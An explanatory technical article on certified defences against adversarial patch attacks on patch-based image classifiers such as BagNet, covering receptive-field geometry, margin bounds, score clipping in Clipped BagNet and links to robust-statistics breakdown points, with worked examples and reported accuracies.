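# Bounding the influence of individual patches in patch-based image classifiers under adversarial attack

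## How patch-based classifiers work and what an adversarial patch is

A patch-based image classifier is a neural network that scores many small regions of an image separately, then combines the scores, usually by averaging them, to classify the whole image. Researchers first built these networks to make decisions easy to trace back to parts of the image. Since about 2020, they have also built defences against adversarial patches on them. An adversarial patch is a small area of an image, such as a printed sticker, whose pixels an attacker chooses to make the classifier get the image wrong. The patch can change only the scores of the regions it overlaps, and the number of those regions follows from simple geometry. Most defences built on these networks work by limiting how much each of those scores can change, which the geometry does not restrict.

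In this literature, "patch" can mean either a small piece of the image that the classifier examines or the attacker's sticker. It is easiest to call the pieces "regions" and keep "patch" for the sticker.

### From pixels to local scores

The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small square of weights, called the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. The network repeats this through dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The last convolutional layer outputs a coarse grid. Each cell holds a long vector of numbers, called a local feature, that summarises one part of the image. The pixels that can affect a cell make up its receptive field.

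Receptive fields grow with depth. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), a paper on one of the main defences, illustrates this with a single row of pixels. After two layers with kernels 3 wide, an output depends on 5 pixels; if one of the kernels is only 1 wide, it depends on 3. Receptive fields grow faster when a layer moves its kernel several positions at a time (the step size is called the stride), because neighbouring cells are then further apart in the original image. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide. The usual input image is 224 pixels wide, so each "local" feature can depend on nearly the whole image.

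To reach a decision, a standard network averages all the local features into one vector and passes it through a linear layer, which multiplies by a table of weights W and adds constants b. The result is one score per class, and the highest score wins. The two steps can also run in the opposite order. With n local features u₁ to uₙ:

W · (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n + b = [(W·u₁ + b) + … + (W·uₙ + b)]/n

On the left, the network averages the features and then classifies once, while on the right it classifies every feature and then averages the results. For example, if a class has weights (2, −1) and no constant, two regions with features (3, 1) and (1, 5) score 5 and −3, which average to 1. The average feature, (2, 3), also scores 1.

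Each bracket on the right-hand side is a local score (or local logit), which is the evidence for a class from one region alone. The two sides are equal because both steps are linear. A defence that changes the local scores nonlinearly before adding them up, by capping them or turning them into votes, has to use the right-hand order, and its outputs will differ from those of the original network.

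Any classifier that ends with global average pooling and a linear layer contains a map of local scores. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses that map to diagnose errors, and finds that a classifier can mislabel an image even when the evidence for the correct class is present. A small object can produce strong local scores, which are then diluted by averaging them with weak or competing scores from the rest of the image.

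### BagNet

In an ordinary ResNet, the receptive fields are so wide that the local scores carry little information about location. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, narrowed the receptive fields by replacing most of the 3×3 kernels in ResNet-50 with 1×1 kernels, which mix the numbers within one cell without using its neighbours. The resulting model, BagNet, has three versions, with receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels square.

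These widths follow from the network's layout. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes the layout of BagNet-33, which it uses to help explain diagnoses. The network starts with a 1×1 kernel followed by a 3×3 kernel, where ResNet starts with a 7×7 kernel. Each of the four stages after that has 3×3 kernels only in its first block. The opening 3×3 kernel gives a field 3 pixels wide. Each later one widens the field by twice the current spacing between cells, and that spacing is 1, 2, 4 and then 8 pixels, so the field grows to 5, 9, 17 and 33. If the last stage has no 3×3 kernel, the field stops growing at 17, and if the last two have none, at 9.

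The "bag" in BagNet's name comes from older bag-of-features methods, which counted the local features in an image and ignored their arrangement. BagNet also ignores arrangement, and Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Heatmaps of the local scores also show that BagNet recognises the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

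Even so, the networks were surprisingly accurate for their time. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, BagNet-33 placed the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images. BagNet-17 did so for 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard method in computer vision. Earlier bag-of-features systems had reached at most 75%. The loss in accuracy is clearer when only the top guess counts. Xiang and colleagues measured 56.5% for BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

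Brendel and Bethge designed their patch-based classifier to be interpretable. Other researchers based defences on a property of the design that ResNet-50 does not guarantee. If an attacker alters one area of the image, the local scores of all regions that do not overlap that area stay unchanged.

### The attack

Most early research on fooling image classifiers studied changes that were spread over every pixel and too small to see. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed the changes to be visible. A standard network, VGG16, classified their photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When they placed a small, garish printed sticker next to the banana, the network classified the new photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence.

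Brown and colleagues made the sticker by pasting a trial version onto many training images, at random places, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". Because they averaged over many backgrounds, the finished sticker worked in new scenes, and anyone could print a copy. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective. They suggest that a classifier has to pick the most salient item in a picture, and that the sticker is more salient to it than any real object. In the physical world, the sticker worked less well against software it had not been trained on. It fooled one phone app only when it filled a large part of the frame.

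Defenders have since settled on a formal version of the attack. Let x be the clean image and m a mask that equals 1 inside one small square and 0 elsewhere. The attacker may produce any image of the form

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and z is any image at all. Inside the square the attacker has complete freedom; outside it, none. The square may lie anywhere, even on top of the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. The defender knows an upper bound on its size and does not know its position. Xiang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and the workings of the defence, and that any wrong answer counts as a success. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, still use essentially this definition. By default it allows one patch, so two stickers on one sign fall outside it, as does a single sticker larger than the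 bound.

This formal attacker is stronger than a real one with a printer, because it can set every pixel in the patch exactly. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a physical patch has to work after it is printed and photographed, and despite changes in viewpoint, distance and light. But a physical patch can be harder to defend against in one respect, because the bound depends on the patch's size in the image, and a sticker of fixed size takes up more of the image as the camera approaches.

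Stickers had mixed results outside the laboratory in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested four recent car models from top-selling brands. The researchers designed stickers against publicly available sign detectors, stuck them on stop signs and speed limit signs, and drove up to the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car, 2 hid the sign in all three runs and 28 never did. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the papers introducing the attacks had reported for stickers transferred to a new model. In announcing the study, UC Irvine (2025) warned that anyone with a computer, free software and a colour printer could make the stickers.

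Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to memory. Once three of the four cars had detected a sign, they retained it until they had driven past its position, even if it had been out of view for a minute. On these cars, a sticker meant to hide a sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Memory can't fully explain the failure, because the stickers worked on one of the three cars with this memory, and all six attacks on the car without it failed. The cars also run object detectors, which locate signs in a scene, whereas the defences discussed here protect classifiers, which label a whole image. The study is evidence that printed patches can defeat a commercial product but seldom transfer between products.

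### How many outputs a patch can touch

Take one row of the grid first. Let the receptive field be r pixels wide and let neighbouring outputs be s pixels apart, so that output number i depends on pixels i·s to i·s + r − 1. A patch p pixels wide that starts at pixel a covers pixels a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when

a − r + 1 ≤ i·s ≤ a + p − 1.

That range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and among that many consecutive whole numbers at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ are multiples of s, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The largest number of outputs that the patch can touch in one row is therefore

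w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

which is the formula that Xiang and colleagues use. The grid has two dimensions, so a square patch touches at most k = w² outputs, and they all lie together in a w × w window.

For a BagNet, the spacing s is 8. A 32 × 32 pixel patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. With r = 17, the formula gives w = (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, so k = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 outputs. A 33 × 33 pixel patch would raise w to 7 and k to 49.

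Changing the receptive field changes both k and the number of outputs in the grid, as the table shows for the same 32-pixel patch. Xiang and colleagues give the grid size for r = 17; the other two sizes follow from fitting regions of width r into 224 pixels at steps of 8. The last column is the accuracy they measured for each undefended BagNet on ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet.

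| Receptive field r | Window w | Affected outputs k | All outputs | Share affected | Accuracy on ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 25 | 729 | 3.4% | 92.5% |
| 17 | 6 | 36 | 676 | 5.3% | 95.9% |
| 33 | 8 | 64 | 576 | 11.1% | 97.2% |

The share of affected outputs always exceeds the patch's 2% share of the pixels, because a region is affected even if the patch overlaps only its edge. Larger regions improve accuracy because they contain more of the object, but the patch then overlaps more of them. ResNet-50 scored 99.6% on the same images, and in that network a small patch lies within the receptive field of most outputs.

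The count k is also a worst case. In the example with two kernels 3 wide, the middle pixel enters the final sum three times and the outermost pixels only once, and this imbalance grows exponentially with the number of layers. A patch at the edge of a region therefore usually affects the region's score much less than one in the middle. Because a guarantee must also hold in the exceptions, k includes every output that the patch touches.

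### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Attacked accuracy is the share it gets right under one particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share it is proven to get right under every patch the threat model allows. A user would like to know the accuracy against the best possible attacker, which is at least the certified accuracy and at most the attacked accuracy.

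Attacked accuracy is the easier of the two to measure, but it overstates a classifier's robustness when the attack is weak. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, from 76.08% to 29.78%. Those patches were made for other models, so an attacker who targeted ResNet-18 directly would probably lower it further. Weak attacks also make defences look more effective than they are. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested defences that have no proof of robustness, with attacks designed for each one. Some held up fairly well, but others were easy to bypass.

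Accuracy under a real attack and certified accuracy can differ widely. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied an existing certified defence to a small network for German traffic signs. The network's accuracy under one real adversarial patch was 72.8%, but its certified accuracy was 1.7%. Retraining the network to suit the defence raised these figures to 80.9% and 53.5%. The patch was designed to fool the undefended network, not to get round the defence, so the retrained network's accuracy under a worst-case patch could be anywhere between 53.5% and 80.9%.

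A certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the proof covers every image an attacker could produce. With BagNet-17, a 32-pixel patch can take 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, each with a vast number of possible contents. Each such patch can change only the scores inside one of 21 × 21 = 441 windows of 36 local scores, and the other 640 scores keep their clean values. The defender assumes the worst about the 36 scores in each window and checks whether the true class still wins. If it always does, no patch of that size can change the prediction.

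The guarantee applies to the clean image, which the user of a deployed system may never see. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for one family of defences that cover up parts of the image, the usual check always fails when a patch has changed the undefended network's prediction. The defence may still return the right label, but it can't certify that label from the patched image.

For a plain BagNet, the check fails earlier, at the step of assigning worst-case values to 36 scores. The network doesn't limit how large a local score can be, so the worst case has no finite value.

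## Why one patch can outweigh the rest of the image

When a classifier averages local scores, the harm a patch can do depends on how many scores it touches and how far it can move each one. Small receptive fields limit only the number of scores. If a patch touches 36 of BagNet-17's 676 local scores and nothing limits their size, those 36 can determine the result on their own. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence for object detectors that uses BagNet, therefore adds what it calls secure aggregation, which combines local outputs in a way that limits the influence of a few corrupted ones.

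### Splitting the margin

The margin is the total score of the true class minus the total score of its strongest rival. The classifier gets the image right when the margin is positive. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, split the margin into a part that the patch can touch and a part that it can't. Pick one position for the patch and one rival class, and let dᵢ be the true class's score in region i minus the rival's score there. Then

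margin = U + V

where U is the sum of dᵢ over the untouched regions and V is the sum over the k regions that the patch touches. Averaging instead of adding divides both parts by the same number, so the winner stays the same.

Let U be the true class's total lead over a rival class in the regions the attacker can't touch, and V its total lead in the k regions the attacker can. The attacker controls only V, and the rival wins once V falls below −U. If the rival's lead is spread evenly over the k touched regions, it must be more than U/k in each. If the scores have no limit, that lead can exceed U/k for any image, so no value of U guarantees that the true class wins.

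Now suppose that every local score has to lie between a lowest value L and a highest value H. The worst that can happen in a touched region is that the true class scores L and the rival scores H, so V can't fall below −k(H − L). The true class is certain to win if

U > k(H − L).

The defender has to check this for every patch position and every rival class, since the attacker may promote a class that ranked third or fourth on the clean image.

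Narrow receptive fields make the attacker's task harder. Suppose the true class leads by 4 in every region of a 224-pixel image and the patch is 32 pixels wide. In BagNet-33, the patch touches 64 of 576 regions, so a rival class needs a lead of more than 512 × 4/64 = 32 in each of them to win. The same calculation gives about 71 for BagNet-17 and about 113 for BagNet-9. Smaller regions force the attacker to produce larger scores, but the network does not limit how large scores can be.

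### An example with ten regions

In a simple example, a classifier adds up scores from ten regions for two classes, A and B. In Image 1, class A is correct. It scores 6 in every region and B scores 2, so A wins by 60 to 20. The attacker's patch touches two neighbouring regions, and in both the attacker sets A's score to 0 and B's to 17.

| Image 1 | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight untouched regions | 48 | 16 |
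| Two touched regions, before the attack | 12 | 4 |
| Two touched regions, after the attack | 0 | 34 |
| Total before the attack | 60 | 20 |
| Total after the attack | 48 | 50 |

B now wins, although eight of the ten regions still favour A by three to one. Here U is 48 − 16 = 32 and k is 2, so B has to lead by more than 16 in each touched region. If B led by exactly 16 in each, the two classes would tie at 48.

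The attacker could also lower A's scores, because only the difference between the classes matters. Setting A to −17 and B to 0 in the two regions gives A a total of 14 and B a total of 16, so B wins again. Adding more regions would not prevent the attack if scores have no limit. With 1,000 regions and the same scores, the untouched margin rises to 998 × 4 = 3,992, but the attacker can still overcome it by giving B a lead of more than 1,996 in each of the two touched regions.

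Image 2 is unattacked, and class A is again correct. A scores 60 in one region and 0 in the other nine. B scores 0 in that region and 2 in each of the others, so A wins 60 to 18. A could be an animal whose face fills one region while the rest of the picture shows grass.

Real networks with small regions rely on large scores like the 60 in Image 2. Xiang and colleagues explain that in such a network only a few regions point to the right class by themselves, and those few need large scores to outweigh the rest. The problem is worse on small, blurry images, where most regions contain too little to recognise. A large local score therefore doesn't prove an attack, and a defence that limits large scores also limits some of the best evidence in clean images.

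Image 2 also shows how much the position of the patch matters. If the patch touches two of the nine weak regions, the untouched margin is 60 − 14 = 46. If it touches the strong region and a neighbour, the untouched margin is −16. The attacker then doesn't need large scores. If the patch erases the evidence, so that both classes score 0 in the two regions, B wins 16 to 0. No limit on the size of scores can protect this image from a patch in that position, because the evidence for A is all in one region.

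### What a patch does to ResNet-50

Xiang and colleagues looked at both quantities in an ordinary network, ResNet-50. They attacked it with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, using 5,000 random ImageNet images and the whole validation sets of ImageNette and CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark with images 32 pixels wide. For each image, they tried five random positions, adjusted the patch's pixels in 500 steps to increase the network's error, and kept the best result. They then used the local scores to find the highest-scoring class for each local output.

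| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong predictions for the whole image, attacked | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The attack almost always succeeded, although it used only five positions per image and stronger attacks were available. A patch covering 3% of the pixels made an additional 24.5% to 41.1% of the local predictions wrong. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to ResNet-50's 483-pixel receptive field, which extends 241 pixels to either side of its centre. A local output at almost any position can therefore depend on every pixel in a 224-pixel image. The part of the field beyond the image's border contains only zeros, which the network adds as padding.

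Many local predictions still survived the attack, because a patch near the edge of an output's receptive field usually has little effect on that output. This tendency isn't guaranteed, so a proof for ResNet-50 has to treat practically all the local outputs as touched. With no untouched regions, U is zero and the condition U > k(H − L) fails however tightly a defender limits the scores. A certificate of this kind therefore needs small receptive fields as well as limited scores.

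The size of the local scores helps explain the failures, since the number of wrong local predictions doesn't fully account for them. On clean ImageNet images, about 60% of the local predictions were wrong, yet ResNet-50 normally classifies 76.1% of whole images correctly. On attacked ImageNette images, 43.6% of the local predictions were still right, yet the network got 99.1% of the images wrong. When Xiang and colleagues plotted the local scores above 20 for the true class and the wrong class that the attack promoted, the wrong class tended to have extremely large scores. The plots for the other two datasets looked similar. The large values already appear one step earlier in the network, in the feature vectors. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that universal patches, which work on many different images, usually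 produce feature vectors with very large norms.

The experiment doesn't establish how much each weakness contributed. Some attacks may have succeeded just by turning enough local predictions towards the same wrong class, and those attacks would have worked even if the scores had been limited. The published figures don't show how the wrong local predictions were divided among the classes.

### Why an undefended BagNet has no certificate

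BagNet fixes the first weakness because a small patch affects few of its outputs. But it still averages their scores, and Xiang and colleagues state that BagNet alone has no provable robustness.

One experiment comes close to directly testing whether one patch can outweigh the rest of the image. It used BagNet-17 with a defence that normally masks the region with the strongest evidence, but with the detection threshold set so high that the defence never masked anything. Clean accuracy was 95.5% on ImageNette and 85.2% on CIFAR-10, but certified accuracy was 0% on both.

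This version of the network replaced negative values with zero, which gave its scores a lower limit but no upper limit. In Image 1, the attacker could no longer set A to −17, but could still set B to 17 or 17,000. A classifier needs both limits, because an attacker can succeed either by lowering the true class's score or by raising a rival's. A lower limit alone is useful against patches that hide an object from a detector. *DetectorGuard* defends against these patches, so it has to guarantee a minimum amount of evidence that the object is there. It also replaces negative values with zero, so a patch can at worst remove the evidence in the regions it touches.

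The scores of a trained BagNet have a maximum, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a network with fixed weights can't turn a limited input into an unlimited output. But the network isn't designed to keep that maximum small, and finding it means tracing the range of possible values through dozens of layers. Chiang and colleagues used this approach, interval bound propagation, in 2020 for the first certified defence against patches. According to Metzen and Yatsura, this defence needs a separate pass through the network for every position of the patch, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 50%. Xiang and colleagues found that it took too much computation to run on images as large as ImageNet's.

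A BagNet's architecture fixes k regardless of the weights, but it doesn't limit the size of the scores. Increasing the weights in the last layer is enough to make the scores larger, so the designer has to build in a limit.

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so a figure of 0% doesn't mean that an attacker can fool BagNet on every image. The case study doesn't show how often attacks on BagNet would succeed, because its attacks targeted ResNet-50.

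### Breakdown point and bounded influence

Statisticians have studied the same weakness of averages since the 1960s. If one number in a list of ten can be wrong by any amount, the mean can be too. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, stays within the range of the other nine.

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the standard measure of a statistic's resistance to corrupted data, the finite-sample breakdown point. This is the smallest fraction of the data that has to change before the statistic can move without limit. For n numbers, it is 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median. One half is also the highest breakdown point possible for any statistic that shifts by c when c is added to every number.

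The breakdown point counts how many observations have to go wrong. A second measure, the influence function, describes how much a single value matters. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes it as the effect of an infinitesimal contamination at a point x. To compute it for a mean μ, give x a tiny share ε of the total weight and divide the change in the mean by ε:

[(1 − ε)μ + εx − μ]/ε = x − μ

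The effect of a single value x on the mean grows without limit as x moves away from the mean, so the mean has unbounded influence. A statistic has bounded influence if the result stays within fixed limits for every x, as the median does.

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, connected the two measures. An M-estimator is the value T at which the pulls of all the observations balance, so that

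ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0,

where the function ψ converts an observation's distance from T into a pull. If the pull equals the distance, T is the mean. Huber showed that if the pull never decreases with distance but has an upper limit, and the method treats high and low values alike, the breakdown point is 1/2. Limiting what each observation can contribute is enough to raise it from 1/n to the level of the median.

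Limiting local scores to a fixed range differs slightly from Huber's method, in which the pulls depend on the distance from T, which moves with the data. An average of numbers between 0 and 10 always stays in that range, even if the attacker changes every number. Davies and Gather point out that a statistic limited in this way has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible. That would be a misleading guarantee for a classifier, which fails as soon as its margin falls below zero.

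A newer definition fits classification better. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) ask how many observations have to change to move a statistic by a chosen finite amount, which for a classifier would be the clean margin. They also define the m-sensitivity, which is the furthest the statistic can move when m observations change. A certificate against patches uses a similar calculation with m = k to find how far the margin can fall when k local scores change, and checks that the margin stays positive. However, a patch changes only neighbouring regions, while their definition lets the changed observations lie anywhere in the data, so a defender who applied it directly would overestimate the danger.

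Xiang and colleagues suggest that a patch defence could replace the average with a method from robust statistics, such as the median or a truncated mean (which leaves out the most extreme values). In the attacked Image 1 of the ten-region example, A leads B by 4 in eight regions and trails by 17 in two. The mean lead is −0.2, so B wins, but the median lead is 4 and would stay there however large the attacker made B's two scores. In Image 2, A leads by 60 in one region and trails by 2 in nine. The mean lead is 4.2, so A correctly wins, but the median lead is −2. The median would misclassify this image even without an attack, because it limits the influence of genuine evidence as well as that of a patch.

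## 2020: clipping and squashing each region's score

A gentler method than taking the median is to limit each local score and then average them. Clipping replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range, while squashing passes every score through a smooth curve that levels off at both ends. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) added squashing, despite its name, to BagNet.

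### Clipping the ten-region example

The table shows what happens when the classifier clips every score before adding, using a hard clip because the arithmetic is easier to follow. Class A is correct in both images. In Image 1, A scores 6 and B scores 2 in every region. In Image 2, A scores 60 in one region, and B scores 2 in each of the other nine. For Image 1, the attacker controls two regions and sets A's score there to the lowest value allowed and B's to the highest.

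| Clipping range | Image 1 under the worst attack (A to B) | Image 2 without an attack (A to B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 48 to 36 | 10 to 18 |
| 0 to 20 | 48 to 56 | 20 to 18 |

Clipping scores to the range 0 to 10 certifies Image 1, because A wins even in the worst case. But it also misclassifies Image 2 without any attack, because it reduces A's score of 60 to 10. Clipping to the range 0 to 20 classifies Image 2 correctly but no longer certifies Image 1.

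If the range starts at zero, no upper limit H works for both images. H must be less than 16 to keep 16 + 2H below 48 in Image 1, but more than 18 for Image 2. A range of 2 to 10 would work for both, since it treats B's scores of 2 in Image 2 as no evidence. But it would also erase the evidence in an image where the right class scores 2 everywhere and its rivals score 0.

A real patch might still fail against the wider range. To win 56 to 48, it would have to push B's score to 20 and A's to 0 in both regions at once, and perhaps no arrangement of pixels can do that.

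The lower limit matters as much as the upper one. With a range of −10 to 10, the attacker could set A to −10 and B to 10 in both touched regions, and B would win by 36 to 28. Replacing negative scores with zero halves the damage each touched region can do. Xiang and colleagues do this by default, because negative scores add little to correct predictions on clean images, but an attacker can use them to reduce the true class's total. In their tests on four networks, clipping at zero lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on ImageNette and 0.6 on CIFAR-10.

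### The function in Clipped BagNet

Clipped BagNet replaces each local score u with

f(u) = tanh(0.05u − 1)

before averaging. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest where its input is zero.

| Local score u | 0.05u − 1 | f(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.762 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.762 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.964 |
| 1,000 | 49 | just under 1 |

Raising a score from 0 to 20 adds 0.762 to the result, but raising it from 60 to 1,000 adds only 0.036. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing from the very large scores that would dominate an ordinary average.

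The scale, 0.05, determines how wide a range of scores produces clearly different outputs. The offset, −1, moves the steepest part of the curve from a score of 0 to a score of 20. Without the offset, negative scores would take up half of the curve's output range. With it, they all map to values between −1 and −0.762, which has an effect similar to clipping at zero but more gradual.

The two numbers affect how much of the evidence in the untouched regions is kept. They don't change the height of the curve, so they don't change the most that a patch can do to one region. If the scale is too small, the leads in ordinary regions shrink towards zero while the attacker's maximum stays the same. If it is too large, the curve becomes almost a step, and a score of 25 counts for as much as a score of 60.

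The effect of squashing depends on the scale of the scores, as Image 1 shows. Its scores of 6 for A and 2 for B become −0.604 and −0.716, so A's lead in each region shrinks from 4 to 0.11. The attack that beat the plain average, with A at 0 and B at 17 in two regions, still succeeds, with totals of −6.03 for B and −6.36 for A. A curve suited to smaller scores, tanh(0.5u − 2), would turn 6 and 2 into 0.76 and −0.76. A would then lead by 12.2 over the eight untouched regions, while the attacker could give B a lead of at most 4 in the other two. A designer therefore has to know how large a network's scores usually are before choosing a curve.

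### The certificate

Because every squashed score lies between −1 and 1, the worst possible result in a touched region is close to −1 for the true class and close to 1 for a rival. The true class's lead there is always greater than −2. With U again standing for its total lead over the untouched regions, this time in squashed scores, the margin after an attack is more than

U − 2k.

The prediction is therefore safe if U > 2k, the condition Xiang and colleagues give for Clipped BagNet. This is the general rule U > k(H − L) with H = 1 and L = −1.

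To check an image, the defender runs the network once and squashes the local scores. For each possible patch position, the defender leaves out the outputs the patch touches and adds up the rest for every class. The defender then compares the true class's lead over its strongest rival with 2k. Weaker rivals don't need checking, because the attacker can add no more to their totals than to the strongest rival's. With BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, this takes 441 comparisons, all using the same set of scores. Xiang and colleagues found that BagNet-17 itself runs about as fast as a standard network, taking 12.1 milliseconds per image compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50.

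That patch touches 36 of 676 outputs, so the true class has to lead by more than 72 over the other 640, an average of about 0.11 per output out of a possible 2. The raw lead this requires depends on where the scores lie on the curve. If the rival scores 20, where the curve is steep, the true class needs about 22.3. The curve is flatter on either side, so the true class needs about 4.5 if the rival scores 0, and about 47 if the rival scores 40.

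By the same calculation, BagNet-33 needs an average lead of 0.25 over its untouched outputs, and BagNet-9 needs 0.07. Narrow regions again make certification easier, provided they contain enough evidence to produce the lead.

A weakness of the method is that the limit has to leave room for the strongest genuine evidence, while most regions produce much less. A region where the true class scores 6 and its rival 2 contributes only 0.11 to the margin. The attacker's influence is limited, but the attacker can still use the full range of the curve in every region the patch touches. Each of those regions can contribute almost −2, which cancels about 18 regions that contribute 0.11.

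The proof depends only on how many outputs the attacker touches, so it also works for two patches if the defender sets k to the total number of outputs they touch. If each patch touches 25 outputs, with no overlap, the required lead rises to 100, an average of 0.16 over the 626 untouched outputs. Xiang and colleagues mention Clipped BagNet as an example of a defence that can deal with several patches for this reason.

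### What a tight limit costs

Xiang and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lose on clean ImageNette images when their scores are clipped. They trained the networks normally and applied the clip afterwards.

| Clipping range | ResNet-50 | BagNet-33 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
| 0 to ∞ | 99.5% | 97.1% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| 0 to 50 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
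| 0 to 15 | 99.5% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| 0 to 5 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 87.9% | 73.8% |

Clipping scores to a range of 0 to 50 reduces accuracy only slightly in any of the networks. At 0 to 5, the loss grows steadily as the regions shrink, from 0.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 to 18.7 for BagNet-9. Networks with small regions lose more because they depend on a few large scores, which clipping reduces. In ResNet-50, many outputs favor the right class, so losing the differences in size between them has little effect on accuracy. But ResNet-50's receptive fields are too large to allow a certificate at any range.

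Clipping reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide before enlargement. With a range of 0 to 5, BagNet-17's accuracy falls from 85.4% to 64.5% and BagNet-9's from 76.4% to 57.1%. BagNet-17 loses slightly more than BagNet-9, so the loss doesn't always grow as regions shrink. Even ResNet-50 loses 3.1 points.

A tighter range lowers the lead that the true class needs for certification. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the true class needs an average lead of more than 2.8 per untouched output at a range of 0 to 50, 0.84 at 0 to 15, and 0.28 at 0 to 5. But clipping also reduces the actual lead wherever the true class scores above the limit. The table shows only the loss in clean accuracy, so we can't tell from it which range would certify the most images.

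A cautious designer could set the upper limit at the largest score found in clean images. Xiang and colleagues note that this would not reduce accuracy on clean images and would still make real attacks harder, because patches tend to produce larger scores than clean images. But such a limit is a weak basis for a proof. In the ten-region example, it would be 60, so the attacker could add up to 120 to B's total in Image 1, where A has only 48 left.

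All of these losses come from networks that were trained without a limit and given one afterward. A network trained with the limit can learn to rely less on a few large scores. Metzen and Yatsura trained networks this way in 2021.

### How many images Clipped BagNet can certify

Xiang and colleagues measured the certified accuracies below, using the original paper's settings, to compare Clipped BagNet with their own defence.

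| Dataset | Patch size (share of pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 94.9% | 74.6% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 94.9% | 60.9% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.9% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 49.5% | 13.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.2% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% |

On ImageNette, limiting each region's score lets BagNet-17, which otherwise has no guarantee, provably withstand any 2% patch on 60.9% of the images. Clean accuracy drops only slightly from the undefended network's 95.9%. On the full ImageNet, clean accuracy drops 7 points from 56.5%, and the guarantee covers a much smaller share of the images.

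Certified accuracy differs more between ImageNette and ImageNet than the difference in clean accuracy can explain. With a 2% patch, Clipped BagNet certifies about 64% of the ImageNette images it classifies correctly, but only 14% of the ImageNet ones. The most an attacker can change the scores is the same on both datasets, so the correct class's lead must be smaller on ImageNet. This is probably because ImageNet has more classes. With 999 wrong classes, many of them similar breeds or objects, at least one usually has a total close to that of the correct class.

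CIFAR-10 and ImageNette can be compared more closely if we assume that Clipped BagNet used 17-pixel regions on both. The 2.4% patch on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images touches 36 of 484 outputs, and a 3% patch on ImageNette touches 49 of 676. In both cases the true class needs an average lead of 0.16 over the others, but certified accuracy is 45.9% on ImageNette and 9.3% on CIFAR-10. The small CIFAR-10 images seem to provide much less evidence per region.

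On CIFAR-10, the older defence by Chiang and colleagues, which traces the range of possible values through every layer, certified more images than Clipped BagNet. Its certified accuracy was 51.9% for the smaller patch and 30.8% for the larger. However, its accuracy on clean images was far lower, at 65.8% and 47.8% respectively. Clipped BagNet kept most of its clean accuracy and could also handle full-size photographs.

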